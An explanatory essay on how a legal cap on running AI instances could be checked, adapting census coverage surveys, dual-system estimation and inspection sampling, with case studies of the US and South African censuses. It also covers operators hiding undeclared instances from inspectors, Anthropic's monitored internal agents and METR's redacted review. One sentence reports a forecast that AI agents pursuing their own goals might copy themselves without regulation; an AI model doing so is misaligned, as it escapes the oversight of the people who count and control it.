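# Counting Digital Minds by Census Methods and Random Inspection

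## What a count of digital minds would count

A digital mind is an AI system, or a software emulation of a brain, with traits that make it a candidate for moral or political consideration. The term leaves open whether the system is conscious. A society worried about the number of such systems could cap how many run at once, or require a licence for each copy. Under either rule, someone would have to check the figures that operators declare.

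Nobody has held a census of digital minds, but statisticians have long estimated how many people a census or population register has missed, and inspectors have long visited randomly chosen sites under nuclear and arms-control agreements. Both practices apply to digital minds only by analogy, and the analogy is strained because, unlike a digital mind, a person can't be copied, paused, or moved to another continent in a few seconds.

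A digital mind is stored as a file, and an operator runs it by loading the file onto accelerators, the specialised chips that fill AI data centres. Each running copy is an instance. Training the original may be very expensive, but a second instance from the same file needs only a share of an accelerator and some electricity. A shortage of chips might still limit the number of instances without any law. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) considers this unlikely. He expects enough computing power for most of the uses people will want, so demand and social comfort would determine the number. He adds that AI agents free to pursue their own goals might reproduce if no regulation stopped them, a possibility his projections leave out. If he is right about supply, a legal cap would keep the number of instances below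 what the available chips could run, and an operator with idle accelerators and waiting customers would have a standing reason to run more instances than it declares.

A midwife, a school or the neighbours can confirm a human birth, and they have no stake in the total. The evidence of a new digital instance is in the operator's own logs. Unless the law provides otherwise, only the operator knows about an extra copy, and the operator gains from it.

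### One model, a hundred companions

Legislators have to define what counts as one digital mind before anyone can check a count. Shiller calls a system a digital mind if it shows several, but not necessarily all, of five traits: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable and distinctive personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. He chose traits that an observer can see from outside, so his definition does not depend on a theory of consciousness. He regards digital minds as still largely hypothetical. The traits are useful for sorting kinds of system but of little use for deciding where one digital mind stops and the next begins, because software can move between machines, split into branches, or share a machine with other software.

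In Shiller's example, one model on one cluster of chips supplies the conversation for a hundred virtual friends, which are AI companions with a lasting personality and a memory of their user. He assumes elsewhere that a virtual friend is active for about six hours a week. The table combines the two assumptions.

| Unit | What adds one to the total | Total for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Stored model | A file of trained weights | 1 |
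| Running process | A copy of the model loaded on the chips | 1, or a few if the operator loads several copies |
| Persistent character | A companion with its own personality and memory | 100 |
| Conversation | A companion talking with its user at a given moment | 3 or 4 on average |
| Amount of computation | As many operations per second as a human brain | About 0.005 |

The conversation row is 100 × 6/168, because a week has 168 hours. The last row uses two more of Shiller's figures: 1.4 trillion operations per second for a mind the size of Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, and 1,000 trillion for a human brain. The same chips doing the same work therefore count as a hundred digital minds or a two-hundredth of one, depending on the unit.

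Each of these units also gives an operator a way to lower the total without changing what customers get. If the law counts stored models, the operator can run any number of companions from one file. If it counts processes, the operator can serve more characters from each process. If it counts persistent characters, which seem closer to what people care about, the operator could merge two of them in its records, because a character at rest is only data. Earlier writers on the subject liked counting computation because it avoids the question of identity. But that method requires a good conversion rate between operations and minds, which nobody has.

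Shiller chooses to count individuals that occupy a social or economic role, so for the cluster he would count the hundred companions that the users see. That is sensible for a forecast, but two of its simplifications would be a problem for a regulator. He ignores digital minds that someone creates and hardly uses, such as the nine personas a customer tries out before choosing a tenth as therapist. He also treats each use as separate, although one system might be a person's therapist, secretary and friend at once. He doubts that this overlap changes his results much, since the uses differ widely in scale, but under a licensing rule someone would still have to decide whether that system needs one licence or three.

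A total could also weight systems differently, whereas a simple head count would treat them as equal. Shiller scores each of five traits from 1 to 3, adds up the scores, squares the sum and divides by 225, so that a system with the top score on every trait gets 1. Virtual friends get 0.87 and virtual employees 0.36. He then multiplies these weights by hours of activity, which reverses the order. In a week, a virtual employee working around the clock accumulates more than eleven times as much weighted activity as a virtual friend active for six hours.

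### Shiller's two estimates

Shiller estimates future numbers of digital minds in two ways, from demand and from the supply of computing power. For demand, he considers more than a dozen uses, from companions and tutors to military drones, and guesses when a workable product will arrive for each and how many customers will adopt it. The medians add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The means are far higher, at 265 million in 2030 and 12.1 billion in 2050, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of artificial employees, researchers or inhabitants of simulated worlds. His high figure for 2030, 2.26 billion, is the sum of the 97.5th percentiles for all the uses. It is better read as a rough ceiling than as a percentile of the total, because it treats every use as if it reached its high estimate at once.

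The supply side is a short formula:

number of minds = *C* × *f* ÷ *b*

*C* is the capacity of the world's AI chips in operations per second, *f* is the fraction of that capacity that runs digital minds, and *b* is the number of operations per second that one mind needs. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2030, *C* is 6.16 × 10²³. If *f* is 0.01% and the small language model is the benchmark for *b*, the result is 44 million digital minds. With the same *C* and *f* but the human brain as the benchmark, the result is about 62,000.

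These inputs are not equally shaky. For 2030, Shiller's lowest and highest scenarios for *C* differ by a factor of about 14. His range for *f* runs from 0.001% to 10%, a factor of 10,000, and he concedes that its ends are not particularly principled, although he thinks the stretch up to 0.1% the most plausible. The two benchmarks for *b* differ by a factor of about 700. Combining all the extremes gives anything from 780 digital minds in 2030 to roughly 76 billion. In the near term, at least, the hardware contributes least to this spread, and the hardware is also the part that an inspector could walk up to and count. (By 2050 the hardware scenarios have themselves drifted apart by a factor of 30,000.)

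The two approaches measure different quantities. The demand estimate counts characters with a role in somebody's life, most of them idle at any given moment, while the supply estimate counts minds that could run simultaneously. If all 4.8 million digital minds in the median estimate for 2030 were virtual friends, only about 172,000 would be running at an average moment. This supports Shiller's claim that computing power will not be the main constraint, because the chips need to run only the active ones. It also means that a legislator who used the demand figure to cap running instances would set the limit about 28 times looser than intended.

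Shiller is open about how speculative this is, and says that a 95% confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude. His report is a good guide to what the numbers depend on, but it is useless as a baseline for testing an operator's declaration, because almost any declaration would fall inside the range.

### A count that one company has published

One current figure shows what a declaration might look like. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a set of metrics for public use and included a snapshot of the company's own numbers. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An agent here is a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry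 out a task of many steps.

The figure covers only one internal platform and excludes the copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, that serve customers. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, has already widened it to "over 30,000" agents at work at the company. Nobody is misleading anyone, and the difference may well be small, but "about 30,000 on the busiest platform" and "over 30,000 in the company" describe different populations. The unit is also unclear. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of June 2026, describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. Whether to count a helper that runs for only two minutes depends on how an agent is defined, and strict and loose definitions could give very different totals for the same afternoon.

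The Anthropic figure of 30,000 agents is a count of working software, not of digital minds, and is interesting because of who did the counting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such products, uses "autonomy" to mean only technical automation without a human in the loop, and explicitly not independent volition. On Shiller's scale, an agent that writes code and then stops would probably score low on personality and lasting goals.

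Anthropic is well placed to count because, as Mint reports, every action of these agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect. Outsiders see only what the company chooses to release. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from AI companies. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor metrics of this kind.

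An outside review of a related question shows the extent and limits of such access. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, with the company's consent and access to its internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details would help rival developers go faster.

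METR came by invitation, but an inspector enforcing a cap would need a legal right of entry. McCandlish's objection would still apply, because an inspector who uses logs to count running instances may also learn what the operator is working on.

### An invented register

Suppose the law requires operators to keep a register of their running instances and the facilities that host them. The register below is invented, with round numbers to make the arithmetic of checking easier to follow.

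- 400 declared facilities, meaning data centres that operators have reported and opened to inspection
- 2,500 accelerators in each, hence 1 million accelerators
- 20 instances on each accelerator, hence 20 million declared instances
- a legal cap of 20 million instances, so that the operators declare exactly what the law allows

A million accelerators is plausible, since Shiller estimates that the world currently produces the equivalent of about 5 million chips a year from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. The figure of 20 instances per accelerator is much less certain. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has a peak speed of 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. Dividing this by Shiller's figure for a very large language model, Llama-3 405B, gives 11 minds on the chip, and dividing it by his figure for the small one gives about 6,400. Real workloads fall short of peak speed,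 but the count still depends heavily on the size of the model. An operator could therefore multiply its population by switching to smaller models, without changing the number of chips an inspector would count.

The cap covers running instances but not paused characters. If every instance were a virtual friend active for six hours a week, and users spread their visits evenly over day and night, 20 million running instances could support 560 million virtual friends. Real users would visit more in the evenings, so the true number would be lower.

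A register can go wrong in two directions. An omission is a member of the population that the count should include and does not, such as an instance that runs undeclared. An erroneous inclusion is an entry that should not be there, for example a duplicate, or an instance that the operator shut down last week. If *T* is the true number, *O* the omissions and *E* the erroneous inclusions, the register shows

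*C* = *T* − *O* + *E*

where *C* now stands for the count. Net coverage error is (*C* − *T*) ÷ *T*, as a percentage. It is negative for an undercount. Gross error is *O* + *E*, with no cancelling.

Suppose the register lists 20 million running instances, which is also the cap. If operators have left out 1 million running instances and another 1 million entries refer to instances that no longer run, the true number is 20 million and the cap holds. The net error is zero and the gross error is 2 million. If they have instead left out 1.5 million instances and 0.5 million entries are outdated, the gross error is still 2 million, but 21 million instances are running. The net error is then about −4.8%, and the operators have exceeded the cap by 1 million. Compliance with a cap therefore depends on the net error. Under a licensing rule, the operators are in breach in both cases, because every undeclared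 instance is an unlicensed copy.

Even honest operators would produce both erroneous inclusions and omissions, because an instance can pause a second after the operator lists it, or start a second after the list is finished. A census handles births and moves by fixing a reference day. A register of instances would need a reference moment, and a rule for software that is moving between two machines at that moment.

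### Estimating a total and catching a false declaration

Someone who doubts the 20 million might want to know how many instances are running or whether the operators have lied, and these questions call for different methods. Census statisticians estimate totals. Their main tool is dual-system estimation, which infers a population, with a margin of error, from two lists and the overlap between them. Arms inspectors look for violations. They judge an inspection plan by its detection probability, the chance that it finds at least one violation of a stated size.

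An excess of 1% would mean 200,000 undeclared instances. An estimate accurate to within 2% either way has a margin of 400,000, so it could not distinguish this violation from full compliance. An inspector who finds a single undeclared instance has shown that the register is wrong without estimating the total. She has not shown how wrong it is, or whether the cause is cheating or a clerical lag of a few seconds. A law that punished every mismatch would punish everyone, so legislators would have to state how large a discrepancy counts as a violation before inspectors could plan a search for one.

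Where the extra instances run also matters. At 20 per accelerator, 200,000 instances fill 10,000 accelerators, the equivalent of four facilities. If the operators spread them evenly over the declared sites, each facility would have 500, or one extra instance on every fifth accelerator. An inspector could then find some at any declared site, provided that she could tell 21 instances on an accelerator from 20. If the operators instead put all of them in four undeclared buildings, the excess would still be 1%, but inspecting all 400 declared facilities would find none of them.

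## Surveys that check a census: the United States in 2020 and South Africa in 2022

A register's omissions cannot be found by examining the register alone. National statistical offices have the same problem with a census, and they usually address it by counting a small part of the country again. This second count, called a post-enumeration survey, is an independent sample survey that the office conducts after the census and matches to it person by person. If the census contains 95 of every 100 people the survey finds, it probably contains about 95% of the whole population, including people in areas the survey did not cover.

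The United States held its first survey of this kind in 1950. According to the Census Bureau's *2020 Post Enumeration Survey Overview*, the survey was a response to a report that more young men had signed up for the military draft than a census had counted. It cost 20 times as much per unit as the census. The Bureau first tried dual-system estimation with such a survey in 1980 and still uses it.

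### Ten thousand small areas, counted again

The 2020 US census used 1 April as its reference day. The survey that checked it covered people in ordinary households and left out remote parts of Alaska and "group quarters" such as student dormitories and nursing homes.

The Bureau sampled places first, then people. It drew 10,000 small areas in the United States and Puerto Rico, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The Census Bureau Should Address Challenges from the 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025). Fieldworkers listed the dwellings they found there, 532,000 in all, without using the census's address file. If they had started from that file, a house missing from it would have been missing from both counts, and comparing them would not have revealed the omission.

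The Bureau selected 168,000 addresses from the new list. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by a National Academies expert panel, gives results for the 161,000 addresses outside Puerto Rico. Interviewers completed 114,000 interviews, found about 24,000 addresses vacant or nonexistent, and got no usable interview at 23,000. They asked who had lived at the address on 1 April 2020. The pandemic delayed the interviews, which ran from late September to March 2021, so some respondents had to recall where they had lived almost a year earlier.

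The Census Bureau then looked for each of these people in the census, using several rounds of matching described in its *2020 Census Operational Assessment*. A computer compared the records first, and clerks reviewed them. Fieldworkers went back to households to settle doubtful cases, and the clerks reviewed the results again. For 5.6% of the people in the survey, the Bureau still could not establish whether the census had counted them, so it estimated the answer statistically.

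Matching finds omissions but not erroneous inclusions, so the Bureau also sampled about 397,000 people from the census's own records in the same areas and checked whether each belonged there. Some records were duplicates, a particular problem in the 2000 census. Others described people who should not have been counted, such as a baby born after 1 April. For some people, the census takers had learned so little that the Bureau had filled in the whole record statistically. Nobody can match these records, which the Bureau calls whole-person imputations, to anyone.

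### From two lists to a total

Let *C* again be the count and *E* the erroneous inclusions, so that *C* − *E* is the number of correct entries. Let *P* be the number of people the survey finds and *M* the number of those who are also correctly in the census. Among the people in the census, the survey has found the fraction *M* ÷ (*C* − *E*). Among the whole population *T*, it has found *P* ÷ *T*. If being in the census makes no difference to a person's chance of being in the survey, the two fractions are equal:

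*M* ÷ (*C* − *E*) = *P* ÷ *T*

Solving for *T* gives the dual-system estimate:

*T* = (*C* − *E*) × *P* ÷ *M*

The survey can be small because only the ratio of *P* to *M* matters. If *r* is the share of census entries that are correct and *m* is the share of people in the survey who have a match, then *T* = *C* × *r* ÷ *m*. Imputed entries count as incorrect because they identify nobody. In 2020, *C* was 323.2 million people in households, *r* was 94.4% and *m* was 94.2%, so *T* was about 323.9 million and the census fell short by about 0.2%. The Bureau's calculation is more elaborate but gives nearly the same figure.

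The estimate includes people who appear in neither count. Their estimated number is the number found only by the census times the number found only by the survey, divided by *M*. This figure is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the formula, because neither count observed these people.

The most important assumption is independence. If people in the census are more likely than others to answer the survey, *M* is too large and the estimate of *T* is too small. The Bureau therefore keeps the two operations apart, with separate address lists. Separation isn't enough if some people are hard for anyone to find. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and a census and a survey each independently find 95% of the residents who are easy to find and 60% of those who are hard to find.

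| Residents | True number | In census | In survey | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 800 | 760 | 760 | 722 |
| Hard to find | 200 | 120 | 120 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 880 | 794 |

The formula gives 880 × 880 ÷ 794, or about 975, for the bottom row, which is 25 people too few. It gives exactly 800 and 200 when applied to each group separately. Statisticians therefore split the population into groups whose members have roughly equal chances of being found. The Bureau used to do this by housing tenure, race and similar traits, and more recently it has used a regression model for the same purpose. Both methods correct only for differences that are recorded in the data. If the 200 hard-to-count people have the same recorded traits as everyone else, the estimate is still 25 too low. Two lists alone can't reveal this error, although three or more sometimes can.

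The formula also needs correct matching. When clerks fail to recognise a true match, *M* falls and the estimate rises, so a misspelt name can add a nonexistent person to the estimate. The population also has to be closed between the two counts. Births and arrivals after the census would look like people the census missed, so the survey asks about the reference day and tries to reconstruct the population as it was then.

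### A good total with bad parts

The Census Bureau (2022) estimated that the census counted 782,000 too few people, a net coverage error of −0.24%. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, was 0.25 percentage points. The shortfall is therefore not statistically different from zero.

The gross error was much larger. The Bureau estimated 18.8 million omissions, compared with about 7 million erroneous inclusions and 11 million imputed people. Some of the omitted people may have been counted as imputations, since a census taker can learn that three people live in a flat without learning who they are. The national total was about right because these errors nearly cancelled, but they did not cancel within every group.

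| Group | Net coverage error | Omissions, % of estimated population | Erroneous inclusions, % of count | Imputed, % of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people in households | −0.24% | 5.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Non-Hispanic White | +1.64% | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Asian | +2.62% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black | −3.30% | 10.2 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Hispanic | −4.99% | 10.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | −5.64% | 13.5 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

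Erroneous inclusions differ little between most of these groups, so omissions account for most of the differences in net coverage. The census missed about one in ten Hispanic residents and one in thirty non-Hispanic White residents. It overcounted White and Asian residents because erroneous and imputed entries for them outnumbered omissions.

The Bureau's estimates of the error also varied by age, sex and housing. They showed a net undercount of 2.79% for children under five and 0.84% for everyone under 18. Among people aged 18 to 29, the net undercount was 2.25% for men and 0.98% for women. Among people aged 50 and over, there was a net overcount of 0.55% for men and 2.63% for women. Renters had a net undercount of 1.48%, and homeowners had a net overcount of 0.43%.

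Statisticians call such gaps between groups a differential undercount. The National Academies panel considers it more worrying than the national error, because Congress divides a fixed number of seats and federal agencies divide fixed sums of money. A census that missed 1% or 2% of every group could be fairer than one with an exact total but large gaps. The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White residents was 6.63 percentage points in 2020, up from 2.37 in 2010.

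Census errors that differ between states can change how seats in Congress are distributed. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports no significant error in the other 36 states or the District of Columbia. When the American Redistricting Project recalculated the distribution with corrected counts for those 14 states, Florida gained three seats instead of one, and Texas gained three instead of two. The panel advises caution about the state estimates because the Bureau derived them from a national model rather than measuring each state directly. Some of the results are also odd. The model shows a significant undercount in Texas but not in California, although both states have large Hispanic populations.

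State officials want a complete census count because their state could lose seats and money if it is undercounted. Under a cap on digital minds, an operator would instead gain from an undercount. If the law also divided the 20 million places among operators, an undercount that varied between operators would favor those that kept the worst records.

When households responded online or by telephone with the identification code that the Bureau had posted to them, 96.9% of the entries were correct, compared with 87.4% when census takers had to rely on a neighbour or landlord. Omissions were most common in districts where few households responded on their own. A register of instances would rely entirely on self-response.

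The survey also had weaknesses. Interviewers failed to get an interview at 16.8% of occupied addresses, compared with 3.6% in 2010. For 11.6% of the people in the sample of census records, the Bureau could not determine whether the entry was correct, compared with 4.8% ten years earlier. The standard errors cover only sampling error, not errors in matching records or estimating missing data. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the methods met federal standards, but it questioned the validity of the results because of the missing data, the small sample and quality checks that staff had carried out late or only in part. The second decimal place in the estimates means little, but the broad pattern is still believable, since the Bureau found much the same groups over- and undercounted in earlier censuses.

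### Children whom neither count finds

The Bureau also checks the census by demographic analysis, which estimates the population from births, deaths and migration, without interviewing or matching anyone. For people aged 75 and over, it uses enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for the elderly. The method gives only a net error, and so far only for the country as a whole. For 2020, the net error was −0.35% in the middle of three scenarios, which ranged from +0.22% to −1.21%. The middle figure agrees well with the survey's −0.24%.

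The two methods disagree about children under five. The survey estimate is −2.79%, and the middle scenario of demographic analysis is −5.4%. The gap was wider in 2010, when the estimates were −0.72% and −4.6%.

Demographic analysis is probably more accurate for children under five. Birth registration in the United States is essentially complete, few small children die, and migration has had less than five years to change their number. The three scenarios differ by less than a percentage point at every age up to 19. They differ by 14 points for Hispanic children under five, mainly because the Bureau can classify a baby by the mother's ethnicity or by either parent's. That choice changes how many children count as Hispanic but not the total number of children.

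In *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today*, the Census Bureau attributes the gap to differences in methodology and does not elaborate. The two-list formula suggests a more specific explanation, though nobody seems to have proved it. A parent who leaves a baby off the census form, perhaps thinking the government wants to count only adults, may well leave the baby out again when a survey interviewer calls. The child is then missing from *C*, *P* and *M*.

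If demographic analysis is right, the census had a net count of 946 for every 1,000 children under five. The survey estimated a shortfall of 2.79%, which implies a true number of 946 ÷ 0.9721, or about 973. The gap between 973 and 1,000 would be fully explained if the census and the survey both missed the same 27 children. The survey would then have measured coverage correctly among the other 973 children but applied the result to a population that was 27 short. Statisticians call this correlation bias, and a larger survey would not reduce it.

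Some disagreements between the methods have other causes. Among people aged 18 to 29, the survey shows an undercount, while demographic analysis mostly shows an overcount. Many students in this age group live in dormitories, which the survey leaves out, and the National Academies panel reports serious problems in how the census counted these students.

### South Africa: a census that missed almost a third

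The United States used its survey to assess the accuracy of its census and left the official count unchanged, whereas South Africa used its survey to replace the count. South Africa's 2022 census counted 42.3 million people in private dwellings, and the statistical office published an estimate of 61.4 million. The net undercount was 31.06%, so the office added another 45 people for every 100 counted.

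Stats SA, the statistical office, explains the correction in Stats SA's *Post-enumeration Survey (PES) 2022* (2023). The reference night for the census was 2–3 February 2022. From June to August, fieldworkers surveyed 840 small areas and got usable answers from 95% of eligible households. The first results, in millions of people, were these:

| | In survey | Not in survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
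| In census | 24.11 | 12.45 | 36.56 |
| Not in census | 17.07 | 8.81 | 25.89 |
| Total | 41.19 | 21.26 | 62.45 |

Stats SA started from 43.96 million census entries and removed 1.65 million erroneous inclusions and 5.75 million records with too little information to match, which left 36.56 million correct entries. The formula then gives 36.56 × 41.19 ÷ 24.11, or 62.45 million before rounding. That total includes 8.81 million people missing from both counts, one in seven of the estimated population, and this figure comes entirely from the assumption of independence.

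With so few matches, small matching errors can change the population estimate substantially. If clerks had failed to recognise 5% of the true matches, the correct number of matches would be 25.4 million and the population 59.3 million, about 3 million fewer than estimated. There is no evidence of a failure on that scale, but South Africa's estimate depended far more on matching than the US estimate did. The long interval between the census and the survey also made matching harder, since people move house and forget where they slept on a particular night in February.

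To refine the result, Stats SA divided the population into classes by province, type of area, sex, age and population group, worked out a correction factor for each class, and multiplied each class's census count by its factor. This gave 61.37 million people in private dwellings, compared with about 60.1 million if a single national factor had been used. Adding the 0.66 million people in hostels and other collective quarters brought the published population to 62.03 million.

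Tom Moultrie, a demographer at the University of Cape Town, co-wrote a critical report for the South African Medical Research Council on the 2022 census. In GroundUp's *"Implausible" 2022 census cost R4-billion*, he calls the undercount the highest the United Nations Population Division has recorded among censuses with an estimated undercount. He also worries that the survey was too small to check the census. Another complaint was timing, since census fieldwork in the Western Cape ended nearly four months after the reference night, as IT-Online reports.

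The critics also ran a check that resembles demographic analysis. They started with the 2011 census figure of 51.8 million, added about 12.4 million births and subtracted 5.9 million deaths, which left 58.3 million. To reach 62.0 million, South Africa would have needed about 3.8 million more immigrants than emigrants in under eleven years, partly during the travel restrictions of the pandemic. People's answers in the census implied a much smaller number. The critics concluded that the published total might be too high by as much as a million, with about half of the excess among White and Indian South Africans.

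Their other main objection is to the precision of the final estimate. Stats SA first estimated the undercount at 29.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 28.0% to 31.2%. The interval around its final estimate runs from 31.05% to 31.07%. The critics suspected a calculation error. Splitting people into classes can make an estimate more precise, but both intervals are based on the same 840 areas, and it is hard to see how data from those areas could measure the undercount to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

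Stats SA rejected the criticism as unfounded and misleading in *Statistics South Africa Responds to Concerns over Census Data Quality* (2024), saying that it had followed United Nations standards and that independent experts had reviewed the results. The Statistics Council, which oversees the office, had already declared the census "Fit for Purpose", according to Stats SA's *Census 2022 Population Count Results* (2023). Stats SA later added that it had rechecked its standard errors and found them correct, and that the critics' check relied on assumptions about births, deaths and migration.

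The office was right on one detail, which was that the critics had quoted preliminary undercount rates. These were 72% for Indian or Asian South Africans and 62% for White South Africans, while the final rates were 42% and 25%. The preliminary table is also odd because every population group in it has a higher undercount than the country as a whole, probably because records with no stated group count towards the national figure but not towards any group's.

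The office's other claim, that the census figures are counts and not estimates, is weaker. The office calls the 62.0 million an estimate in its own survey report, and a census that reached 42.3 million people in private dwellings cannot have counted 61.4 million. The migration check is the critics' best argument because it uses none of the survey's assumptions, but it isn't conclusive, since migration is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. Stats SA also found that the critics had repeated a mistake in its published figures, and that the census had recorded about 1.1 million immigrants since 2011, not the 0.6 million they had used. This correction still leaves most of the 3.8 million unexplained.

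The two sides' estimates differ by about a million people, or 1.6% of the population. An error of that size may be tolerable for planning schools, but in a count of instances it could hide a 1% breach of the cap.

### The same method on the invented register

An inspector could treat the register of 20 million running instances like a census. She would need two samples, as the US Census Bureau did. For the first, she would draw entries from the register and check whether each instance was running at the reference moment. If 2% were not, she would estimate that 400,000 entries in the register are erroneous and 19.6 million are correct.

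For the second sample, she searches for running instances without consulting the register and looks up each one afterwards. Suppose that she finds 10,000 and that 9,500 are in the register. The estimate is

*T* = 19,600,000 × 10,000 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 20.63 million

The net coverage error is (20 − 20.63) ÷ 20.63, or about −3.1%. The operators have left out roughly 1.03 million instances, but the 400,000 outdated entries offset part of that omission in the total. The operators are about 630,000 instances over the cap. If the inspector had picked her 10,000 instances one by one at random, the margin of error from that sample would be about 90,000 either way. In practice she would find many instances at each of a few facilities, which would widen the margin.

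This arithmetic also works for digital minds, but its assumptions are harder to meet. US fieldworkers could see houses from the street, whereas an inspector in a data centre sees racks of machines and has to use software to find out what is running on them. If the operator's software draws on the same database that produced the register, the second list is a copy of the first. All 10,000 instances then match, and the estimate drops to 19.6 million, well under the cap.

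Matching is also harder, because two instances from one file can be identical except for an identifier that the operator assigned. If the inspector fails to recognise 1% of the true matches, *M* falls from 9,500 to 9,405 and the estimate rises by about 208,000, a false violation equal to 1% of the cap. If an undeclared instance carries the identifier of a declared one, the inspector records a false match, which lowers the estimate and hides a copy.

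The interval between the two counts can also make new instances look like omissions. Suppose the number of running instances is steady, each runs for an hour on average, and each is equally likely to stop at any moment. Six minutes after the reference moment, about 9.5% of the running instances would be new. An inspector who took them for omissions would conclude that a perfect register was missing nearly a tenth of the population. The US interviewers avoided this error by asking people where they had lived on 1 April. The inspector would need the starting time of every instance, which is recorded in the operator's log.

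These problems all concern instances the inspector might come across. Suppose operators also run instances in undeclared buildings, and she searches only declared facilities. The hidden instances are not in the register, so *C* and *E* stay the same. She cannot find them, so *P* and *M* stay the same too.

| Instances at hidden sites | Estimate | True number running | True net coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
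| None | 20.63 million | 20.63 million | −3.1% |
| 1 million | 20.63 million | 21.63 million | −7.5% |
| 5 million | 20.63 million | 25.63 million | −22.0% |

The formula accounts for instances missing from both lists only if they had some chance of appearing on either. Instances at a hidden site have no such chance. Searching ten times as many accelerators in the declared facilities would narrow the margin of error around 20.63 million, but the estimate would still omit the hidden instances.

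To find the hidden instances, the inspector would have to sample territory, as the US Census Bureau did, and look for data centres in every area in her sample, including areas in other countries. The probable undercount of American children under five was found because hospitals and registrars had recorded the births, but instances have no such outside record.

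## Duplicates and departures: the 2000 US census and Sweden's population register

Wrongly included records can distort a count as much as omissions do. After its 2000 census, the United States learned how common duplicates are. In Sweden's population register, the bigger problem is people who have emigrated but are still listed.

In March 2001, the US Census Bureau's post-enumeration survey indicated a net coverage error of −1.18%, a shortfall of about 3.3 million people in households. By 2003, Bureau staff had reanalysed the same interviews and put the error at +0.49%, a surplus of about 1.3 million. No earlier coverage survey had indicated a surplus for the whole country. Mulry's *Summary of Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation for the U.S. Census 2000* identifies undetected duplicates as a major source of error in the first estimate.

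*The 2000 Census* (2004), an expert review by the National Research Council, gives the first estimate a standard error of about 0.4 million people. The revision changed the estimate by 4.6 million, more than eleven times the standard error. The standard error did not cover mistakes that interviewers and clerks made in every sampled area.

### How a student could count twice

Suppose a student lives in a dormitory in Ohio, and her parents in Texas also put her on their census form. The census now has two records of her. Under its rules only the Ohio one is correct, because she sleeps there most of the time. If her parents' street is in the survey, an interviewer asks them who lived at the address on 1 April 2000, and they may well name her again. If they repeat this mistake, the survey matches the census at that address, and the clerk who compares them accepts the Texas record as correct.

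The clerk could not see the Ohio record because clerks searched only the sampled blocks and, in some cases, the blocks around them. They looked no further because a person counted anywhere else was by definition counted in the wrong place. The survey relied on interviews to identify people who really lived elsewhere, but its questions about second homes, moves and dormitories were not good enough. When the Bureau later searched the whole census for the people in the survey, it linked 6.08 million of them (scaled up to the whole country) to records outside the search area, although all had said they lived at the sampled address and had not moved. About 3.24 million of these also had a matching record at home.

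In the two-list formula, a duplicate mistaken for a correct entry adds roughly one nonexistent person to the estimated population. According to the National Research Council's *Letter Report from the Panel to Review the 2000 Census* (2001), the Bureau concluded that its survey had identified 12.5 million erroneous entries and missed as many as 3–4 million more, mostly duplicates. These missed entries are enough to explain most of the reversal.

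The Bureau found the duplicates thanks to new scanning equipment. In 2000, for the first time, software converted the names and other details on the forms into electronic text, so a computer could search the entire country for pairs of matching records. The search led to an estimate of 5.8 million duplicates, even after the Bureau had deleted 3.6 million records from dwellings that appeared twice on its address list.

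A nationwide search by name can pair two different people by accident, so expert clerks reviewed the results and agreed with about 95% of the pairs. A separate check against government files gave 6.7 million duplicates, though the clerks doubted some kinds of duplicates that only those files had revealed. The computer also missed some duplicates, finding 1.2 million within the sampled areas on its own, compared with 1.9 million when clerks helped.

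Most causes of duplication are innocent. Mulry lists moves, visits to relatives, holiday homes, students, and children who split their time between separated parents. People aged 18 to 29 were 16.5% of the census population but 24% of the duplicates. In a quarter of the duplicate pairs in ordinary households, both records came from forms that households had posted back, the kind of response the Bureau trusted most.

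To correct the estimate, the Bureau counted each pair as one correct entry. Where it could tell which record was right, as with the student's dormitory, it used that one. Otherwise it gave each record a probability of about one half of being correct. Since the net surplus was only 1.3 million despite 5.8 million duplicates, the 2000 census must also have missed at least 4.5 million people.

Duplicates persisted despite better detection. The *2010 Census Coverage Measurement Estimation Report* estimates that there were 8.5 million in the 2010 census, although that census's net error was only +0.01%.

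### The dispute over correcting the count

The Bureau had planned to build survey corrections into the official 2000 totals, including those used for apportionment, the division of seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The House sued, and in *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999) the Supreme Court ruled that the Census Act forbids statistical sampling in the apportionment totals. The government had relied on a section of the Act that permits sampling in general terms, but the majority held that another section, which authorises sampling "except" for apportionment, amounts to a ban. Opponents had also argued that the Constitution's words "actual Enumeration" rule out an estimate, but the Court did not need to decide that question.

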